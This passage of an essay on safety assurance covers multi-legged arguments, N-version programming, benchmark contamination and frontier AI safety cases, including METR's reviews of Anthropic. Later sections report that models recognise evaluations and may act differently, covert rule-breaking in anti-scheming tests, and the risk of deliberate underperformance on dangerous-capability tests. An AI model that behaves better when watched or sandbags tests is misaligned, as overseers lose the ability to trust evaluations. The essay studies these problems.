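A second leg with a different assumption can bring doubt below that limit. With a and p both at 10%, testing alone gives 81% confidence. A proof whose assumption has a 10% chance of being false gives 90%. If the two assumptions are independent, the combined doubt is 10% × 19% = 1.9%, so confidence is 98.1%. But if the assumptions are always true or false together, confidence is only 90%, the same as with the proof alone.

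Bloomfield and Littlewood consider full independence between the legs unlikely. If the engineers misjudged how people would use the system, an assessor should also wonder whether they wrote the right specification. The legs can also conflict. A single test failure refutes the proof leg's claim that there are no faults and leaves only the testing leg to support the overall claim.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

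The best-known evidence against assuming independence concerns programs rather than arguments. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs would fail independently. Engineers had hoped to combine such programs by majority vote.

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on the same million cases.

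Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of them. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Drawing students from two universities didn't prevent this, since each shared fault identified in a preliminary analysis occurred in programs from both.

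Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one problem and short programs, and they do not conclude that voting is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though the average would have been below one if the failures had been independent.

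### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on input x. For two programs picked at random, the chance that both fail on the same input is the average of θ(x)², which equals

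(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result under independence. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail, which is rarely true. Later papers, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe these differences between inputs as variation in "difficulty".

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and half of all programs fail on each of them, while none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

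In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, each program fails once in 5,000 runs on average. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion runs. When the chance of failure varies realistically between inputs, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. On inputs on which more than half of all programs fail, adding more programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

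### Two test sets with the same gap

The same reasoning applies to test sets, with faults in the detector in place of difficult inputs. Some faults are easy to find with any test set, while nearly every test set misses others.

Suppose neither of two test sets contains snow, and the only unsafe stop-sign detectors that pass the first test are those that fail only in snow. Without snow, these detectors work as well as safe ones, so they pass the second test just as often. The probability that a detector is safe is therefore still 83% after it passes the second test, even if the second set came from another company's cars in another country, and passing a hundred more tests without snow would not raise it.

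A small set of snowy scenes would provide much stronger evidence. If 95% of safe detectors pass it but only 5% of those with the snow fault do, a pass raises the probability that the detector is safe from 83% to 99%. When choosing a second test set, a team should therefore ask which faults the first could have missed.

### When good news lowers confidence

Adding a second kind of evidence can reduce confidence, even when that evidence supports the safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of an argument with two legs, testing and proof. In one example, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96% on their own. With both,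 confidence is only 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone.

The reason is that this assessor thought the program had only about a 1% chance of being free of faults, so the successful proof is a surprise. The program could be free of faults, but the specification could also be wrong, since the model assumes that any program will pass verification against a wrong specification. The proof raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. The assessor also believes that if the specification is wrong, the reference standard for the tests is probably wrong too, in which case the clean test record is weak evidence.

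Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold exactly these beliefs. In a more ordinary example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. The second leg therefore helps, but it doesn't reduce doubt to the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

The warning about surprising results is useful for learned components. If a detector finds every sign in 10,000 images of dense fog, an assessor should check for leakage before trusting the score.

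### Proof, review and the inside of the model

Formal verification, the mathematical proof in these examples, can cover every input its specification describes, including untested ones. A learned component has no full specification, so engineers can prove only narrower properties of it. For instance, the fog proofs that Paterson and colleagues describe have the same gaps as the test images and do not yet scale to many industrial networks.

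The software that applies the brakes is easier to verify than the detector because it has a written specification. A proof that the car will brake whenever the detector reports a sign in five successive frames doesn't depend on any images. But the proof supports a different part of the safety claim and cannot make up for a detector that misses signs.

Expert reviewers can question things that a test does not check, such as the labels, the safety requirement or the list of weather conditions. A reviewer from northern Sweden, for example, might notice that the list omits snow before anyone has collected footage of it. Bishop and colleagues expect expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty about a system comes from gaps in people's knowledge.

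Expert review relies on the experts not sharing the developers' blind spots, and it gives no error rate. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants for more than a century, despite peer review and repeated experiments. Two teams that review the same documents may also both accept any errors in them.

Analysing a model's internals means studying which input features and which activity inside the network lead to its answers. This could reveal that a sign detector relies on the colour red, even if every sign in the test set is bright red. The analysis assumes that the method correctly identifies what the model uses. It is better at finding faults than ruling them out, because analysts who find no reliance on colour may have missed some other shortcut.

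It can also guide testing, as when Sahu and Carlan generated images to trigger unfamiliar activity in their stop-sign recogniser.

### Doubts before numbers

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, requires assessors to address such doubts explicitly. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess a case by its logic, the challenges to it, its probabilities and the remaining risks. Assessors check that each claim follows from the evidence and claims beneath it. They also look for "defeaters", reasons a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The team must refute each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible.

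For the two test sets without snow, the defeater would be "the detector may fail in snow, and neither set would reveal it". The team could refute it by testing in snow, but not by passing another test on clear roads. They could also remove snow from the operational design domain and show that the car will not drive in it.

The assessors estimate probabilities only after this. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90% confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent, which gives 89.5%.

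This last figure is too low, because testing alone already gave 95%. If diversity is the only thing in doubt, the worst outcome is that the code analysis adds nothing and confidence stays at 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that all of them could give implausible results, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. In one method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Methods that average confidence over many claims can hide a single low-confidence claim. If 19 claims each have 95% confidence and the twentieth has 5%, the average is still 90.5%.

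Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject an argument with such a weak claim before anyone calculated anything. Their reply deals with the extreme examples, but the remaining probabilities are still personal judgements, and writing them as decimals can make them look like measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

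Describing a probability in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision makers interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that a proper risk assessment needs a number for confidence in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, add that developers of the most advanced AI often cannot make a yes-or-no claim that a system's risk is acceptable.

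Numbers are most useful for checking how much a decision depends on independence. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, confidence is 98.1% if the assumptions behind the test and the proof are independent, and 90% if they always fail together. A team that needs only 90% confidence does not have to settle how independent the assumptions are, but a team that needs 95% has to find out what the test and the proof have in common.

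## Can general-purpose models be tested on data they have not seen?

Overlap between test and training data is especially hard to detect for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on text from much of the public web and seldom disclose exactly what they used. A notified body that has both the training and test scans for a medical device can search them for shared patients, but an outside tester of a language model usually has only the test questions.

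The range of uses also makes general-purpose models hard to test. The stop-sign detector has one task, and its engineers can list the main conditions it will operate in. People ask a language model to fix software, explain a blood test or draft a will, and nobody knows in advance how common each use will be. Testers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. If a model gets 10,000 school mathematics questions right, its error rate on similar questions is probably very low, but testers still don't know its error rate on wills.

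Testing a general-purpose model on data it has not seen is much easier when the safety claim is narrow. A law firm that wants a model only to summarise contracts could test it on confidential contracts its lawyers wrote after the model's training ended. The result would support a claim about that firm's contracts, but the developer needs much broader evidence because it releases the model to everyone.

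### How test questions reach the training data

Researchers call it "contamination" when benchmark questions leak into a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. Text collected from the web for training may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. Developers may later train the model on collections of questions and answers that resemble the benchmark. Some developers include benchmark questions on purpose to rank higher.

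*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts a test as contaminated if the training data contain its questions word for word, questions with the same meaning, or even just other questions from the same source. Under the last definition, an ordinary held-out test set is contaminated, because the developer splits a benchmark at random and trains on one part. This strict definition makes sense for a general-purpose model because people read a score on a mathematics benchmark as a measure of general mathematical ability, and a model trained on half the benchmark may have learned the habits of the people who wrote it. A stop-sign detector that will be used only in the 20 towns where the team filmed, by contrast, should be tested on footage from those towns.

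*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites one study that found contamination rates of up to 91.8% on popular benchmarks, with nearly all major models affected, and another that found contamination increasing over time. These rates do not measure how much contamination raised scores, because a model may have seen a question without learning its answer, or might have answered it correctly without having seen it.

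### Looking for contamination

A developer can search its own training data for benchmark questions. *IronLLM* (2026) describes two such searches. The first looks for training documents that share many five-word sequences with the questions, giving more weight to rare sequences. The second converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for training examples with similar numbers. This can find reworded questions, but the developers ran it only on the examples of instructions and answers from a later stage of training. Both searches could miss a reworded question in the main training text.

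Outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model itself. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on, so an unusually high probability for a test question may mean that the question was in the training data. However, *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which this signal was often too weak to distinguish modern models' training text from other text.

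Testers can also change the names and numbers in a question and see whether the model still gets it right. A large drop in accuracy across many questions suggests that the model had learned the originals. A small drop is harder to interpret because the new versions may be slightly more difficult, as Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs probably were.

Writing new questions is more expensive. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned more than 1,000 problems to match a popular benchmark in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but many of the most advanced ones scored about the same. Scores on an old benchmark can therefore be too high for some models and fairly accurate for others.

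Familiarity with an old question can also cause mistakes on a new one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had either solved a well-known puzzle without accounting for a changed detail or accepted a false premise.

### What fresh and private questions cost

Good new questions are expensive. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. Even so, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions its researchers checked closely had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

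The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check for overfitting. The researchers could find the errors only because they could read the questions. Keeping a benchmark entirely private prevents outsiders from practising on it, but also from correcting it.

Kelly and colleagues checked their questions extensively before making most of them private. They wrote 315 groups of similar questions and had four people answer one question from each group. They removed 64 groups because too few people answered correctly, then another 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar faults. That left 136 groups of four questions. They published 112 of these 544 questions and kept 432 private.

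Keeping a test private does not guarantee that it stays out of training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach a new model indirectly, for instance if its developer trains it on another model's answers. Testers also have to send their questions to the developer if a model runs only on the developer's computers. Kelly and colleagues used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to select their questions between May and July 2026, before nearly all the models in the final test came out. There is no sign that any developer trained on the questions, but their secrecy depends on how the developers handle customer data.

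Who holds the private questions also matters. Kelly and colleagues work for Google, and they tested Google's models among others. A safety case would be stronger if an organisation with no model in the test held the questions. That organisation could also limit how often each developer received a score.

### Right once, and right every time

A model that answers an unseen question correctly may still get it wrong the next time, because language models usually generate text partly at random. It may also fail when someone phrases the question differently. Kelly and colleagues measured both problems with 136 groups of questions. Each group contains an original question and three variants with the same logic, such as a new scene in which the model has to count similar objects. Each model answered every question six times.

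The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. That chance averaged 86% across the five models and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The calculation penalises occasional mistakes heavily. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four drawn at random are all right is

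[c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)] / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

The score for a question is 1 when all six answers are right, but only one-third when five are. The score for a group is the product of the scores for its four questions, so a model that gets 23 of the 24 answers right scores 33%.

Small differences in ordinary accuracy can become large when a model must answer correctly many times in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 91.2%, but when 16 correct answers in a row were required, they scored 92.4% and 63.0%. Some of Claude's failures were refusals to answer. A company that wants software to process thousands of forms unchecked should care more about the second pair of figures.

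Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had already failed it. The test is therefore unusually hard, and the best models' score of 86% does not mean that they fail 14% of ordinary requests. People would not get a perfect score either. All four people were right on only 86 of the 136 original questions (63%), even though Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that more than one person got wrong.

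The results also show that a model's performance on one unseen question can be a poor guide to its performance on similar ones. In one group of four questions about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, but the other three in only 11 of 324. A tester who had written only those three would have missed the weakness.

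### Models that recognise a test

A test measures how a system behaves in use only if the system treats test and real cases alike. Language models can sometimes tell them apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mix of test and real transcripts and asked which were which. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

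A model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in the two. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside tests.

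The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of them. A tester runs 299 tests without a failure and uses the zero-failure bound to claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Only about 60 of those tests could have revealed a failure, so the bound should be about 5%. If the model recognises every test, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

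A model can recognise the style of a test it has never seen, so keeping the questions secret does not prevent it from detecting that it is being tested. Testers can make their tests more like real use, check the model's reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, and compare the results with records of actual use. None of these methods is conclusive. For example, a model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its answer.

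### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Several groups have proposed safety cases for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers could use safety cases to make their own decisions and to inform regulators. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument. The simplest is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it do so.

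Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with others on a template for such an argument about cyberattacks (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI*). The developer builds the argument in four steps:

1. Describe how someone could use the model to cause serious harm, for example a criminal group attacking a power company.
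2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the difficult parts of that attack.
3. Decide how to run the tests, with the model working alone or helping a person.
4. Show that the model does too poorly on the tasks to add an unacceptable risk.

The argument needs evidence that the list of attacks is complete enough, that the tasks are no harder than the real steps, and that the testers got the best performance they could from the model. The last matters because the developer wants the model to fail. Careless testing may make a stop-sign detector look worse than it is, but when the test is for a dangerous ability, it makes the model look safer than it is. Testers therefore have to give the model good tools, enough time and sometimes extra training on the task.

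For an inability argument, any error from contamination is on the safe side, unlike in other tests. If the tasks were in the training data, the model may succeed on them without having the general ability, and so look more dangerous than it is. Test recognition is the more serious concern, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.

An attacker can often try again, so one success may be enough. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 tries has a 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety case should use the chance of at least one success for dangerous tasks and the chance of succeeding every time for tasks people depend on.

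Such an argument can fall short even if its conclusion is right. For example, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

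METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of this evidence appeared only after the model's release, so it could not have supported the release decision.

Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

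### Outside evaluators and the EU code

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Its safety chapter applies to the models that could pose the most serious risks. Developers who sign it commit to evaluating these models rigorously, which includes keeping test data out of training and guarding against models that underperform on purpose. They must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model.

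A developer can do without outside evaluators in two exceptional cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked for evaluators early and could not find suitable ones. In the first case, the comparison between the two models is a crucial part of the safety case, and it is unfair if it relies on benchmarks that were in the new model's training data but not the other's. Developers could often use the second exception if few organisations have the necessary skills.

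Outside testing also depends on access. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, which suggests that a developer can refuse outside testing. In a written answer in December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the government said that the AI Security Institute continued to test the world's most capable models before release.

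An outside evaluator may also run few tests of its own. METR (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of access. METR was not paid for the assessment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A safety case that cites such an assessment should state which scores came from the evaluator's own tests.

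### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR got much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

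METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Access to private documents let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the August risk report described the acceleration as not yet a factor of two. METR used the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

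METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Its analysis was independent, but the benchmark scores came from Anthropic. If some of those benchmarks had leaked into the training data, METR could have seen faster improvement than really occurred. Testing the same models on new questions would have been a useful check for this.

The public can verify even less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on the missing material, but it could not publish the material itself. By contrast, Sato of METR explained that the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions.

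### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a UK parliamentary committee from the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, adds that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. White accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

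The concern about rivals is reasonable, because if AI-accelerated research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would make the danger worse. But a second evaluator could examine the evidence without publishing it. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, made a similar point in a reply on the same day, 4 December. He asked for the full report in confidence by 11 December, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

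In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that privileged access can work at all. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has social ties to the people it assesses. METR itself discloses these ties. METR publicly found Anthropic's February evidence inadequate, which counts against this criticism. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of at least one later review. They add that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

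Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. To allow a repeatable test without publishing its secrets, a developer could keep a fixed copy of the model and let a second evaluator test it with new private questions, using the first evaluator's written method.
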